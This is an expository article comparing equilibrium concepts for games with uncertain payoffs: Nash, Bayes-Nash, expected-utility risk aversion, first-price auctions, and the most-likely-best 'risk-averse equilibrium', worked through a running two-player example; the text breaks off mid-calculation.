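# Equilibrium concepts for games with uncertain payoffs, compared with Nash and Bayes-Nash equilibrium

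## Nash and Bayes-Nash equilibrium when payoffs are random

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game has a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Textbook games usually have fixed payoffs, but in practice payoffs are often random even when everyone's actions are known. For example, two firms may each know that the other will launch a phone this autumn, but not whether their own phone will sell.

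An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player wants to deviate alone. When payoffs are random, what a player wants depends on how that player ranks gambles. Economists usually assume that players rank gambles by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Nash equilibrium and Bayes-Nash equilibrium both rest on this assumption. Nash (1950) defined Nash equilibrium in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, built the framework that extends it to players who know things the others do not, which gives Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

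Theorists have since proposed other rankings, in which a player compares actions by the probability that each turns out to be best, by a quantile of the payoff, by the average payoff minus a penalty for variance or bad tails, or by the worst-case payoff. Each ranking leads to a different equilibrium concept, for which Nash and Bayes-Nash equilibrium are the standard of comparison. Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether it agrees with Nash equilibrium, depends on the ranking.

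### Strategies, best responses and a small game

In Nash's paper, each player has finitely many actions, and every action profile (one action per player) gives each player a definite payoff. Players may randomize by choosing a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their own actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. When players mix, Nash defines each player's payoff as its expected value.

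A best response is a strategy that ranks highest under a player's ranking rule, given the other players' strategies. Under Nash's rule, it is a strategy that maximizes the player's expected payoff against those strategies. Nash said that one profile "counters" another if every strategy in it is a best response to the other profile. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

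In a game with random payoffs, each payoff is a random variable whose distribution the players know. Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020) study such games in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*. The running example here is their first example, with each narrow bell-shaped hump of probability shrunk to a single point. Player 1 picks U or D, and player 2 simultaneously picks L or R.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
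|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 2 with probability 0.6, 7 with 0.4 (mean 4) | 3 for certain (mean 3) |
| Player 1 plays D | 1 with probability 0.6, 6 with 0.4 (mean 3) | 2 with probability 0.7, 12 with 0.3 (mean 5) |

Each cell gives one payoff distribution, from which the two players draw independently. At (D,R), both receive 12 with probability 0.09, both receive 2 with probability 0.49, and one receives 12 and the other 2 with probability 0.42. Both players know the table, but for now neither sees any draw before moving.

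### Where the randomness comes from

Chance can enter a game in four ways, and a player may have good reason to treat them differently.

Payoff noise is randomness within a cell of the payoff table, and it remains after all moves are public. Mixing by the other players makes a player uncertain about which column (or row) will be played. A player's own mixing is their random choice among actions. Private types are facts that one player knows and the others can only guess at, such as a firm's costs.

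Suppose player 2 plays L with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3. Each of player 1's actions is then a single gamble that combines the payoff noise with player 2's mixing. U gives 2 with probability 0.4, 7 with probability about 0.27, and 3 with probability about 0.33. D gives 1 with probability 0.4, 6 with probability about 0.27, 2 with probability about 0.23, and 12 with probability 0.1. Both gambles have a mean of 11/3, or about 3.67, but D gives 2 or less in 63% of cases, compared with 40% for U, and only D can give 12.

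A player who goes by expected payoff is indifferent between two options with the same expected payoff, and would be equally happy to let any coin toss decide between them. Such a player does not care whether a risk comes from nature, the opponent or the player's own coin. However, a firm might be insured against bad weather but not against a rival's change of plan, and its managers would then want to know which risk they faced.

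### The mean game

Under expected payoffs, and with no private information, payoff noise drops out of the analysis altogether. Write X(a) for a player's random payoff at action profile a, and m(a) for its mean. Suppose the players choose their strategies independently, and that nobody's choice depends on the draws, which holds because nobody has seen them. The probability of reaching profile a is then the product of the probabilities with which the players choose their parts of it. Call this product σ(a). The player's expected payoff is

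E[X] = Σ σ(a) · m(a), summed over all action profiles a.

The right-hand side depends on the random payoffs only through their means. It is therefore also the expected payoff in the mean game, the ordinary game whose payoffs are the fixed numbers m(a). Every strategy profile gives each player the same expected payoff in both games, so the players' best responses are the same and the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

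The argument requires only that the means exist and that payoffs are measured in utility, so that each player wants to maximize the average payoff. The draws need not be independent. If the two players' payoffs at (D,R) were always both high or both low, each player's expected payoff there would still be 5 and the mean game would not change.

Harsanyi's general theory includes the same step. He divided the players' uncertainty about payoffs into what at least one player knows and what no player knows, and removed the second part by taking expected values under each player's own subjective probabilities. Two players who disagree about the odds of a good draw can therefore still have a mean game, in which each player's payoffs are the means under that player's probabilities.

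In the running example the mean game is this, with player 1's payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| D | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

(U,L) and (D,R) are both equilibria, because switching alone would lower either player's payoff from 4 to 3 in the first and from 5 to 3 in the second. To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that player 2 plays L. Player 1 expects 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q from U and 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q from D. These are equal when q = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so player 1 must play U with probability 2/3 for player 2 to be willing to mix. Each player's expected payoff is 4 in (U,L), 5 in (D,R) and 11/3 in the mixed equilibrium. Nash noted that in two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give a player the same expectation, but that this need not be true in general, and it is not true in this game.

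Reducing random payoffs to their means ignores how widely the payoffs vary. All three equilibria stay the same if the gamble at (D,R) is replaced by a certain 5, or by a 5% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. Yekkehkhany and colleagues object that someone who plays only once cannot rely on the law of large numbers to turn an average into an actual result. But a player loses nothing by looking only at means if they play many such games, or if their payoff numbers already reflect their dislike of risk.

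### Why an equilibrium always exists

Nash's whole paper takes up little more than a page, because a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani had published in 1941 does most of the work. Consider the rule that assigns to each strategy profile the set of all profiles that counter it. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this rule, meaning a profile that belongs to its own set. Kakutani proved that a fixed point exists under four conditions:

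1. The set of all strategy profiles is non-empty, bounded and closed (it includes its own edges), and it is convex: the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
2. Every profile has at least one best response.
3. The set of best responses to any profile is convex. If two strategies are both best, every blend of them is best as well.
4. Best responses survive in the limit. If a sequence of profiles approaches P, and a sequence of best responses to them approaches Q, then Q is a best response to P. Mathematicians call this a closed graph.

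In a finite game with expected payoffs, all four conditions hold. Condition 1 holds because the mixed strategies of a player with two actions form a line segment, those of a player with three actions form a triangle, and so on. Condition 2 holds because a finite list of expected payoffs always has a largest member. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so a strategy that is best all along a convergent sequence is also best at its limit.

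Condition 3 needs the most care. It holds here because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so a mix of actions earns the weighted average of those actions' expected payoffs. Any mix of best actions is therefore as good as each of them. For example, if U and D are both worth 11/3 to player 1, then so is playing U 90% of the time and D the other 10%.

In the running example, player 1's best response depends on q, the probability that player 2 plays L. It is D when q is below 2/3 and U when q is above 2/3. At q = 2/3, every mix of U and D is a best response. A graph of player 1's best probability of playing U against q is therefore flat at zero below 2/3, vertical at 2/3, and flat at one above it. Player 2's graph has the same shape with the axes exchanged. The two graphs cross at three points, which are the three equilibria.

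Now suppose that player 1 dislikes randomizing, even slightly. At q = 2/3, U and D are still equally good, but every mixture of them is worse. The vertical line shrinks to two separate points, and the mixed equilibrium disappears. The running example still has its two pure equilibria. In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. For any pair of pure strategies, the loser wants to switch, and the only equilibrium is for both to randomize evenly. If either player refuses to randomize, the game has no equilibrium.

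Quasi-concavity, a weaker property than linearity, is enough for condition 3. A ranking is quasi-concave if averaging two options is never worse than the worse of them. If two strategies tie for best, any blend of them is then also best. For a ranking other than expected payoff, this is usually the first property to check when asking whether an equilibrium must exist. Without it, a player's best responses may have a gap where the equilibrium would have been. Not every gap rules out an equilibrium, as the running example shows, but Nash's proof no longer applies.

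### Players with private information

So far, no player has had private information. Harsanyi studied games in which players are unsure of each other's payoffs, and he began with an infinite regress that had held up earlier work. What player 1 should do depends on what player 1 believes about player 2's payoffs, on what player 1 believes player 2 believes about player 1's payoffs, and so on.

Harsanyi avoided an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs by giving each player a type, which sums up everything the player privately knows: their own payoffs, resources, and beliefs about the other players. Nature draws all the types from a probability distribution that every player knows, called the common prior, and shows each player only their own type. Each player's beliefs then follow from this distribution as conditional probabilities. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and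 neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other has found out. He replaced this with a game in which a lottery settles all of these before the firms choose their prices. The firms know the lottery's odds and see part of its result.

A strategy in such a game names an action, or a mixture of actions, for each type the player might be. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, every type's choice maximizes that type's expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and given beliefs about their types that follow from the common prior by Bayes' rule. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi showed that the Nash equilibria of the game with the lottery correspond exactly to the Bayesian equilibria of the original game.

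Harsanyi's equivalence holds only when the players' beliefs can come from a single common prior, and not every set of beliefs can. *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, calls the common prior a strong assumption.

A Bayes-Nash equilibrium always exists when the numbers of players, actions and types are all finite. *Bayesian Equilibrium Existence Proof* treats each type of each player as a separate player, which gives an ordinary finite game. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, which specifies what each type should do. Reinhard Selten had privately suggested the same approach to Harsanyi. With infinitely many types, an equilibrium is not guaranteed, and some two-player games with finitely many actions have no well-behaved equilibrium, not even an approximate one.

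### The running example with a secret

Suppose player 1 privately sees their own payoff at (D,R) before moving. Player 1 then has two types. The low type, with probability 0.7, would get 2 there, and the high type, with probability 0.3, would get 12. The other draws stay hidden, so the players replace them with their means as before. Player 2 learns nothing and still expects 5 at (D,R), because player 2's draw there is independent of player 1's.

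If player 2 plays L with probability q, the low type gets 3 + q from U and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from D. U is better by 1 whatever player 2 does, so the low type plays U. Player 2 therefore expects U with probability at least 0.7. L is better than R for player 2 whenever that probability is above 2/3, so player 2 plays L. Against R, the high type would get 12 from D and 3 from U, but against L it gets 4 from U and 3 from D, so it also plays U. Each step is forced, so the only equilibrium, in pure or mixed strategies, has both types playing U and player 2 playing L.

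The same result comes out of writing down player 1's four possible plans in advance. The table shows expected payoffs, player 1's first.

| Player 1's plan | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U for both types | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| U if low, D if high | 3.7, 3.7 | 5.7, 3.6 |
| D if low, U if high | 3.3, 3.3 | 2.3, 4.4 |
| D for both types | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |

The old equilibrium, (D,R), is now the bottom right-hand cell and is no longer an equilibrium. If player 2 plays R, player 1 can use the information to switch to U after a low draw and get 5.7 instead of 5. Player 2 then does better with L, 3.7 against 3.6, and once player 2 plays L, player 1 has no reason to play D. If the probability of a low draw were below 2/3 instead of 0.7, there would be a second equilibrium in which the high type plays D and player 2 plays R.

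Both players lose the equilibrium worth 5 because player 1's information is private. If player 2 also saw player 1's draw, they could settle on (U,L) after a low draw and (D,R) after a high one, for average payoffs of 6.4 to player 1 and 4.3 to player 2. A related exercise in *Lecture 13* of Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) illustrates how learning something can hurt the learner. The task is to find a game in which a player earns more without knowing the opponent's type than by knowing it.

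The same lecture has a more extreme case, in which types differ only in what they know. Two players gain only if both attack and conditions are good, and a failed attack loses a player more than a successful one gains. Only player 1 learns whether conditions are good. If they are, player 1's machine sends a message to player 2's machine, which sends back a confirmation, which the first machine confirms in turn, until a message gets lost. Each player sees how many messages their own machine has sent, and that number is the player's type. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that in the only equilibrium nobody ever attacks, even if each message is very unlikely to be lost. Attacking is too risky for a player whose machine has sent no messages, which makes it too risky for the next type, and so on through all the types.

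### Planning ahead and deciding on the spot

In the running example, the table of plans is an ex ante view, in which player 1 picks a complete plan before learning the type. The argument that went through the low and high types separately is an interim view, in which player 1 knows the type and chooses only an action. Both views led to the same equilibrium, and under expected payoffs they always do, provided that every type has positive probability.

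Here is the proof for finitely many types. Write p(t) for the probability that a player turns out to be type t, and V(s | t) for that type's expected payoff when everyone follows the plans s. The player's ex ante payoff is the weighted average

V(s) = Σ p(t) · V(s | t), summed over the player's types t.

The term for type t depends on the player's own plan only through what the plan prescribes for type t.

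Suppose first that the plans form an interim equilibrium, so no type can gain by changing its action. Then each term in the sum is as large as the player can make it, given what the others do. The sum is therefore also as large as possible, so the plans form an ex ante equilibrium.

For the converse, suppose the plans form an ex ante equilibrium, but some type t could gain an amount g > 0 by switching to another action. If the player changes the plan only for type t, the terms for the other types stay the same and the ex ante payoff rises by p(t) · g. This is positive because p(t) is positive, so the player had a better plan, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

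In the running example, the plan "U if low, D if high" against L gives the high type 3, whereas U would give it 4. The ex ante loss is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, the difference between 3.7 and 4 in the table. If the high draw had probability zero, the plan would pass the ex ante test but still fail the interim one. Harsanyi states that a player who maximizes the overall expectation also maximizes the expectation for every type, except perhaps types that occur with probability zero. Osborne and Rubinstein rule out this exception by assuming that every signal a player might receive has positive probability.

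The single-type switch needs care. Brown University's notes derive the same equivalence by iterated expectations, but in the harder direction they treat the type's expected payoff as a constant and move it outside the average over types. That step is invalid because the expected payoff varies with the type, although the conclusion is correct.

There is some doubt about which of the two views describes the players better. Real players seldom exist before they have their costs, tastes or information, and Harsanyi regarded the ex ante stage as unrealistic. In *Part II* he warned that it can mislead in cooperative games, where players negotiate agreements, because it treats them as committing themselves before they know their types. For Bayes-Nash equilibrium under expected payoffs, the choice is a matter of convenience. However, both halves of the proof rely on an expectation being a weighted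 sum with a separate term for each type, and Liu (2026) points out in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* that the two views can differ once players are averse to risk.

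## Risk aversion inside expected utility

On the classical view, risk aversion does not require a new equilibrium concept. The payoffs in Nash's and Harsanyi's papers are utilities rather than sums of money, and utilities can already reflect how much a player dislikes a gamble. An analyst who reads the payoffs in the running example as money, averages them and looks for an equilibrium will find a risk-neutral Nash equilibrium, which describes players who care only about average money. For any other players, the analyst should first convert the money into utility and then look for a Nash equilibrium.

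### Utilities instead of money

The conversion rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. If a person can rank any two gambles, ranks them consistently, treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and satisfies the independence axiom (explained below), they behave as if they attached a number u(x) to every outcome x and chose the gamble with the highest expected value of u. Only the zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

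An expected-utility maximizer is risk-averse if their utility curve is concave, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Such a player prefers receiving a gamble's average for certain to taking the gamble. With u(x) = √x, an even chance of 0 or 16 has a mean of 8 but an expected utility of 2, the same as receiving 4 for certain. The certain amount a player values as much as a gamble is called the gamble's certainty equivalent, which here is 4.

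The theorem partly answers Yekkehkhany and colleagues' objection to using averages in one-off games. The axioms are about single choices, and someone who satisfies them maximizes expected utility even in a game they will play once. The objection still counts against averaging money.

The analyst replaces each random payoff X(a) with its expected utility E[u(X(a))], which gives a mean game in utilities. Nash's existence proof applies to this game unchanged, because expected utility is linear in probabilities even when u is a nonlinear function of money.

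### The running example with risk-averse players

A common choice of utility function has constant relative risk aversion, with a single parameter r:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r), or ln x when r = 1.

At r = 0 the player cares only about the expected amount of money, and a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. Risk aversion is "relative" in the sense that doubling every payoff leaves the player's choices unchanged. The table gives the certainty equivalent of each cell of the running example when its payoffs are money. Each cell needs only one number because both players face the same distribution there.

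| | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (U,L) | 4 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 2.80 |
| (U,R) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (D,L) | 3 | 2.05 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| (D,R) | 5 | 3.42 | 2.96 | 2.67 |
| Pure equilibria | (U,L), (D,R) | (U,L), (D,R) | (U,L) | (U,R) |

Two of the four comparisons have the same result at every r in the table. Player 1 prefers U against L because U gives 1 more than D in both the good case and the bad case, and player 2 prefers R against D. The other two comparisons are between a gamble and the certain payoff of 3 at (U,R).

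If player 2 plays R, player 1 chooses between a certain 3 from U and the gamble on 2 or 12 from D. Apart from r = 1, where the equation holds trivially, the two are equally good when

0.7 · 2^(1−r) + 0.3 · 12^(1−r) = 3^(1−r),

which gives r ≈ 1.44. Above that value U is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and (D,R) stops being an equilibrium. If player 1 plays U, player 2 chooses between a certain 3 from R and the gamble on 2 or 7 from L. The corresponding equation has its solution at r ≈ 1.54, and above it player 2 switches to R. Both players then end up with a certain 3 at (U,R), a cell that either of them would leave if they went by average money.

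These results assume that both players have the same r. If player 1 has r = 2 and player 2 is risk-neutral, the only equilibrium is (U,L). If player 2 has r = 2 and player 1 is risk-neutral, the only equilibrium is (D,R). An analyst therefore needs to know each player's degree of risk aversion.

The analyst also needs to know whether u applies to the game's payoffs alone or to each player's total wealth. Suppose it applies to total wealth and each player already has 10. At r = 2, the gamble at (U,L) is worth the same as a certain gain of 3.60, and the gamble at (D,R) the same as a certain gain of about 3.89. Both exceed 3, so (U,L) and (D,R) are equilibria again.

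Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, gives general results for games without payoff noise. He holds fixed how players rank the pure action profiles and changes only how they rank gambles over them. He shows that the set of rationalizable actions never shrinks as players become more risk-averse. Rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated deletion of actions that are not a best response to any belief about opponents' remaining actions.

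For example, suppose T pays 10 against L and nothing against R, B pays the reverse, and M pays 4 against either. A risk-neutral player never chooses M, because for any belief about L and R, either T or B has an expected payoff of at least 5. With square-root utility and an even chance of L or R, T and B each give an expected utility of about 1.58 and M gives 2, so M can be a best response.

The opposite happens in the running example, where every action is rationalizable at r = 0 but only U and L are rationalizable at r = 1.5. Weinstein's result does not apply there because each cell is itself a gamble, so a change in r can change how players rank the cells.

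### Whose mixture changes

Some games have only a mixed equilibrium, and in these a player's own risk aversion affects the opponent's behaviour instead of their own. Take a game with the following money payoffs, player 1's first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 16, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 9, 1 | 4, 0 |

Player 2 maximizes expected money and is indifferent between L and R only if player 1 plays T half the time. This condition does not depend on player 1's utility function, so player 1 plays T with probability 1/2 however risk-averse they are.

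Let q be the probability that player 2 plays L. It has to make player 1 indifferent between T and B:

q · u(16) + (1 − q) · u(1) = q · u(9) + (1 − q) · u(4).

If player 1 maximizes expected money, q = 0.3. With u(x) = √x (r = 0.5), the indifference condition becomes 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 2(1 − q), so q = 0.5. T is the riskier row, so a risk-averse player 1 is willing to play it only if the 16 is more likely than in the risk-neutral case.

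The change benefits player 1, whose average money rises from 5.5 to 7.5. Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, prove that in a mixed equilibrium a player's average money rises with their own risk aversion if they prefer the same column whichever row they play. When all eight payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, they find that at least a little risk aversion raises a player's average money in more than three out of four games with a mixed equilibrium. They contrast this with bargaining, where risk aversion weakens a player because they fear a breakdown in talks more. They make no claim about whether the player is happier.

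The mixed equilibrium of the running example works the same way. If player 1 has log utility and player 2 maximizes expected money, player 1 still plays U with probability 2/3, but player 2 plays L with probability 0.22 instead of 2/3.

This prediction could easily fail to describe how people play. Player 2 has to know player 1's utility function and adjust to it precisely, but gains nothing by doing so, because at equilibrium every mixture gives player 2 the same expected utility. Experimenters have tested predictions of this kind in games like matching pennies.

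### Bidding in a first-price auction

Risk aversion changes a player's own behaviour in a first-price sealed-bid auction. Each of n bidders submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Each bidder knows their own value v for the item and that the others' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A bidder's value is their type, so the solution is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If all bidders have constant relative risk aversion r, with r below 1, a winner who bids b gets utility proportional to (v − b)^(1−r), and a loser gets zero.

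Suppose that every rival bids a fixed fraction k of their value. A bid of b beats a given rival if that rival's value is below b/k, which has probability b/k, and it beats all n − 1 of them with probability (b/k)^(n−1). The bidder therefore chooses b to maximize

(b/k)^(n−1) · (v − b)^(1−r).

The logarithm of this expression has its maximum at the same b. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(n − 1)/b = (1 − r)/(v − b), and so b = (n − 1)v / (n − r).

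The logarithm is strictly concave in b, so this is the only maximum. The bid is a fixed fraction of v, so the strategy is a best response to itself. The formula requires r below 1 because otherwise the utility of winning nothing is minus infinity.

With two bidders, the risk-neutral bid is v/2 and the bid at r = 0.5 is 2v/3, so a bidder with a value of 0.6 raises their bid from 0.3 to 0.4. A higher bid works like insurance against losing the item, but the other bidder also bids more. The bidder therefore still wins 60% of the time, and their average profit falls from 0.18 to 0.12. The seller's average revenue rises from 1/3 to 4/9. With ten bidders, the bid rises only from 0.9v to about 0.95v, because competition already keeps profit margins small.

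The rivals' fraction k has dropped out of the answer, so a bidder does not need to know exactly how risk-averse the others are, as long as the chance of winning is proportional to the bid. According to *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auctions*, a page on the economics teaching site EconPort, William Vickrey found the risk-neutral formula in 1961. In 1982 James Cox, Vernon Smith and co-authors extended it to bidders whose degrees of risk aversion are drawn independently from a known distribution.

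In their model the formula holds only up to a cut-off value. If some of the two bidders' possible types are risk-neutral, those types never bid more than 1/2. A bidder with r = 0.5 bids 1/2 at a value of 0.75. Above that value, raising the bid adds less to the chance of winning, so bids rise more slowly.

Gentry, Li and Lu (2015), in *Existence of Monotone Equilibrium in First Price Auctions with Private Risk Aversion*, later gave a full proof that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists when each bidder's value, starting wealth and degree of risk aversion are all private. The three may be correlated for any one bidder. In this equilibrium, bids rise with value and with risk aversion. Bids fall as starting wealth rises under constant relative risk aversion, but starting wealth has no effect under constant absolute risk aversion, where adding a fixed sum to someone's wealth never changes their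 choices.

### What the classical position requires

One of the classical position's two main requirements is that the utilities are common knowledge, or at least that everyone knows the distribution they come from. This is hard to satisfy because players can see the monetary payoffs but not each other's r, and a shift in r from 1.5 to 1.6 is enough to change the equilibrium of the running example.

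The other is the independence axiom. If a person prefers gamble A to gamble B, they must also prefer "A with probability α, otherwise C" to "B with probability α, otherwise C", for every gamble C and every α above zero. Because C is the same in both, it should not affect the comparison.

For example, someone might prefer a certain 3 to the gamble on 2 or 12 at (D,R). If the chosen option is instead delivered only with probability 0.1, and the payoff is 1 otherwise, the choice is between a 10% chance of 3 and a gamble with a 7% chance of 2 and a 3% chance of 12. Someone who valued the 3 for its certainty may now prefer the gamble. Many people would find this reasonable, but no utility function can represent both preferences.

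Lecture slides from Columbia University list the independence axiom among the conditions for an expected-utility representation. In a game, the axiom lets the analyst replace a cell's random payoff with a single number that stays the same whatever else might happen. It also makes any mixture of two equally good actions as good as each of them, which is condition 3 in Nash's existence proof. Rules that rank gambles by a quantile, or by the mean minus a penalty for variance, break the axiom and can lose both properties.

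Whether a rational person must obey the axiom is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences. A critic can accept that utility is curved and still hold that a reasonable person may care about a gamble's overall spread.

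### When players do not know each other's risk preferences

Harsanyi's types can represent private risk preferences, provided that the distribution of types is common knowledge. Suppose that in the running example player 1 is risk neutral, while player 2 is risk averse (r = 2) with probability π and risk neutral otherwise. Only player 2 knows their own type. The risk-averse type plays R whatever player 1 does. If player 1 plays U, the risk-neutral type plays L, so player 1 faces L with probability 1 − π. U is a best response only if this probability is at least 2/3, so π must be at most 1/3.

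With π = 0.4, player 1 expects 3.6 from U and 3.8 from D, so plays D. Both types of player 2 then play R. (D,R) is an equilibrium for every π, and it is the only one when π, the probability that player 2 is cautious, exceeds 1/3.

Mourdoukoutas, Boonen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to insurers who set premiums without knowing how risk-averse their competitors are. Each insurer has exponential utility, and its strategy is a premium for every degree of risk aversion it might have.

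Xu and Su (2025), in *Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Incomplete Information*, distinguish random noise in a player's own decision problem, such as the size of next year's claims, from ignorance of the rivals' risk preferences. Players are averse to the noise and evaluate it with a risk measure, a rule that turns a random loss into one number and gives bad outcomes extra weight. But they take a plain average over the rivals' possible types.

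This approach keeps Harsanyi's treatment of types but departs from the classical position on payoff noise, since a risk measure need not satisfy the independence axiom. Xu and Su give conditions under which an equilibrium exists where each player's action changes continuously and in one direction as their risk aversion increases. They apply the model to competition among reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers. Liu instead assumes that players know each other's risk preferences, to isolate the effects of risk aversion.

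Tao and Xu (2024), in *Generalized Bayesian Nash Equilibrium with Continuous Type and Action Spaces*, keep expected utility but let a player's available actions depend on the player's type and on what rivals do. A type in their model is any private parameter, such as a firm's costs, so it could also be a degree of risk aversion. They prove that a continuous equilibrium exists under moderate conditions. If a player's available actions depend only on the player's own type, the equilibrium is unique under a further monotonicity condition. They also give an example with several equilibria when the available actions depend on rivals as well.

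Risk aversion can enter Tao and Xu's model through the constraints. When firms share a scarce resource, requiring only that supplies suffice on average is too lax, so Tao and Xu suggest limiting the average shortfall in the worst cases, where the share of cases counted as worst is specified.

Su and Xu (2025), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, address how much errors in an estimated type distribution matter when players choose from a continuous range of actions and maximize expected utility. Each player's utility must curve downwards in their own action by at least a minimum amount, and the effect of a rival's action on a player's marginal utility must be small compared with that curvature. With two players, it is enough that a change in one player's strategy becomes smaller after passing through both players' best responses. Repeated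 rounds of best responses then converge on a single equilibrium.

Under further conditions, Su and Xu also bound how far the equilibrium can move when the true distribution differs from the assumed one. Their uniqueness condition excludes games with several equilibria, such as the running example at low r. In that example, a small error in π near 1/3 can remove an equilibrium.

*Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) covers players who do not know the distribution of types and learn about it from data. In one version, a player applies a risk measure to the rivals' types under each plausible distribution, and then a second risk measure across the distributions. In the other, the player first merges the plausible distributions into one, weighted by how likely each is, and applies a single risk measure to the result. The two versions are equivalent for a player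 who maximizes expected utility, because averaging under each distribution and then across distributions gives the same result as averaging under the merged distribution.

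## Choosing the action most likely to turn out best

Risk-averse players who maximize expected utility still take averages, but of utilities instead of money. The risk-averse equilibrium (RAE) proposed by Yekkehkhany and colleagues doesn't use averages. Each player chooses the action most likely to pay the most in a single round, given what the others do. Because this rule ignores how much more one action pays than another, it is debatable whether it is risk-averse at all.

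### Games played once

The rule is meant for players who meet once or a few times. If they meet a few times, the rule is applied to each action's total payoff over those rounds. The argument against using expected payoffs is that someone who plays once cannot rely on the law of large numbers. This matters most for players who could not survive a loss.

The paper's example is the smartphone market. Amazon stopped making its Fire Phone after about a year and lost at least $170 million on it in a single quarter. Microsoft bought Nokia for $7.2 billion and gave up making phones a few years later. Both companies could absorb the loss and try something else, so the paper accepts expected payoffs as a model of how such firms compete. A firm worth $500 million would have to stake most of its resources on one phone, and if the phone failed, the firm would have no later rounds in which to recover the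 loss.

This is an argument about bankruptcy, which a concave utility function already accounts for. With log utility, for example, no gamble that risks losing everything is worth taking. The smartphone case does not show that a one-time player should maximize the chance of having picked the best action. That goal suits someone who must later justify the choice, such as a manager whose board will ask whether another option would have done better.

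The RAE paper also suggests elections as an example, because a candidate wants to win, not to maximize the average number of votes. But RAE compares a player's payoff with what the same player would have received from other actions, not with the opponent's payoff. A candidate who only wants to win can be modeled with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The expected payoff is then the probability of winning, so Nash equilibrium already covers this case.

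*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) had already raised the problem of single rounds. It interprets a player's revenue in the usual theory as a long-run average over repetitions. In a single round the revenue is a random variable, and random variables have no natural order, so the definition of equilibrium needs a substitute for "at least as large as". RAE compares actions by their probability of turning out best.

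### Where the rule came from

In 1980 Sigal, Pritsker and Solberg proposed choosing the route through a network that is most likely to be the fastest. Yekkehkhany, Arian and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Explore-Then-Commit Algorithms for Finite-Time Bandits*, applied the same idea to a version of the bandit problem in which a gambler tests several slot machines with unknown payouts and then has to commit to one. A doctor is in a similar position after comparing treatments in simulations or in mice, because the patient will receive only one.

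In their example, one machine pays about 3 on average and another about 3.8, but the first pays more than the second in 60% of cases. They also object to rules that penalize variance, because someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose one machine has mean 10 and variance 10, another has mean 1 and variance 1, and the first always pays more. A gambler who minimizes the variance minus ρ times the mean picks the worse machine whenever ρ is below 1. The most-likely-best rule has no such parameter and picks the better machine.

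The paper also gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate the probabilities. If each of K machines is tested 2·ln(2K/ε)/Δ² times, then with probability at least 1 − ε, the chosen machine's chance of being best is less than Δ below the highest. For two machines, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 877 tests of each. A firm launching its first phone has far fewer, so its probabilities may be little more than guesses.

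The equilibrium concept has had three names. Yekkehkhany's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits and Game Theory*, called it the R-ABADI equilibrium, short for "Risk-Averse Best Action Decision with Incomplete Information". Abadi is also his mother's maiden name. The journal version, *Stochastic Superiority Equilibrium in Game Theory* (Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi, 2021), dropped "risk-averse" from the name and softened the argument. The 2020 paper suggested that maximizing expected payoff may not be rational in one-off games, whereas the journal abstract states only that players may choose to do something else. Other researchers later used the name "risk-averse equilibrium" for a different concept, based on mean and variance.

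### The probability matrix

For a given player, let b be the actions of all the others, and let p(a, b) be the probability that the player's action a gives a payoff at least as high as every alternative would when the others play b. An action is a best response to b if no other action has a higher p. A strategy profile is an RAE if each player uses only best responses.

In the running example each player has two actions, so p is the probability that one beats the other. Yekkehkhany and colleagues assume all payoffs are independent draws.

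1. Player 2 plays L. U pays 2 or 7 and D pays 1 or 6. U wins whenever it pays 7, which has probability 0.4, and also when it pays 2 and D pays 1, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The total is 0.76.
2. Player 2 plays R. U pays 3 for certain and wins unless D pays 12, so its probability is 0.7.
3. Player 1 plays U. R pays 3 for certain, and L wins only when it pays 7, which has probability 0.4.
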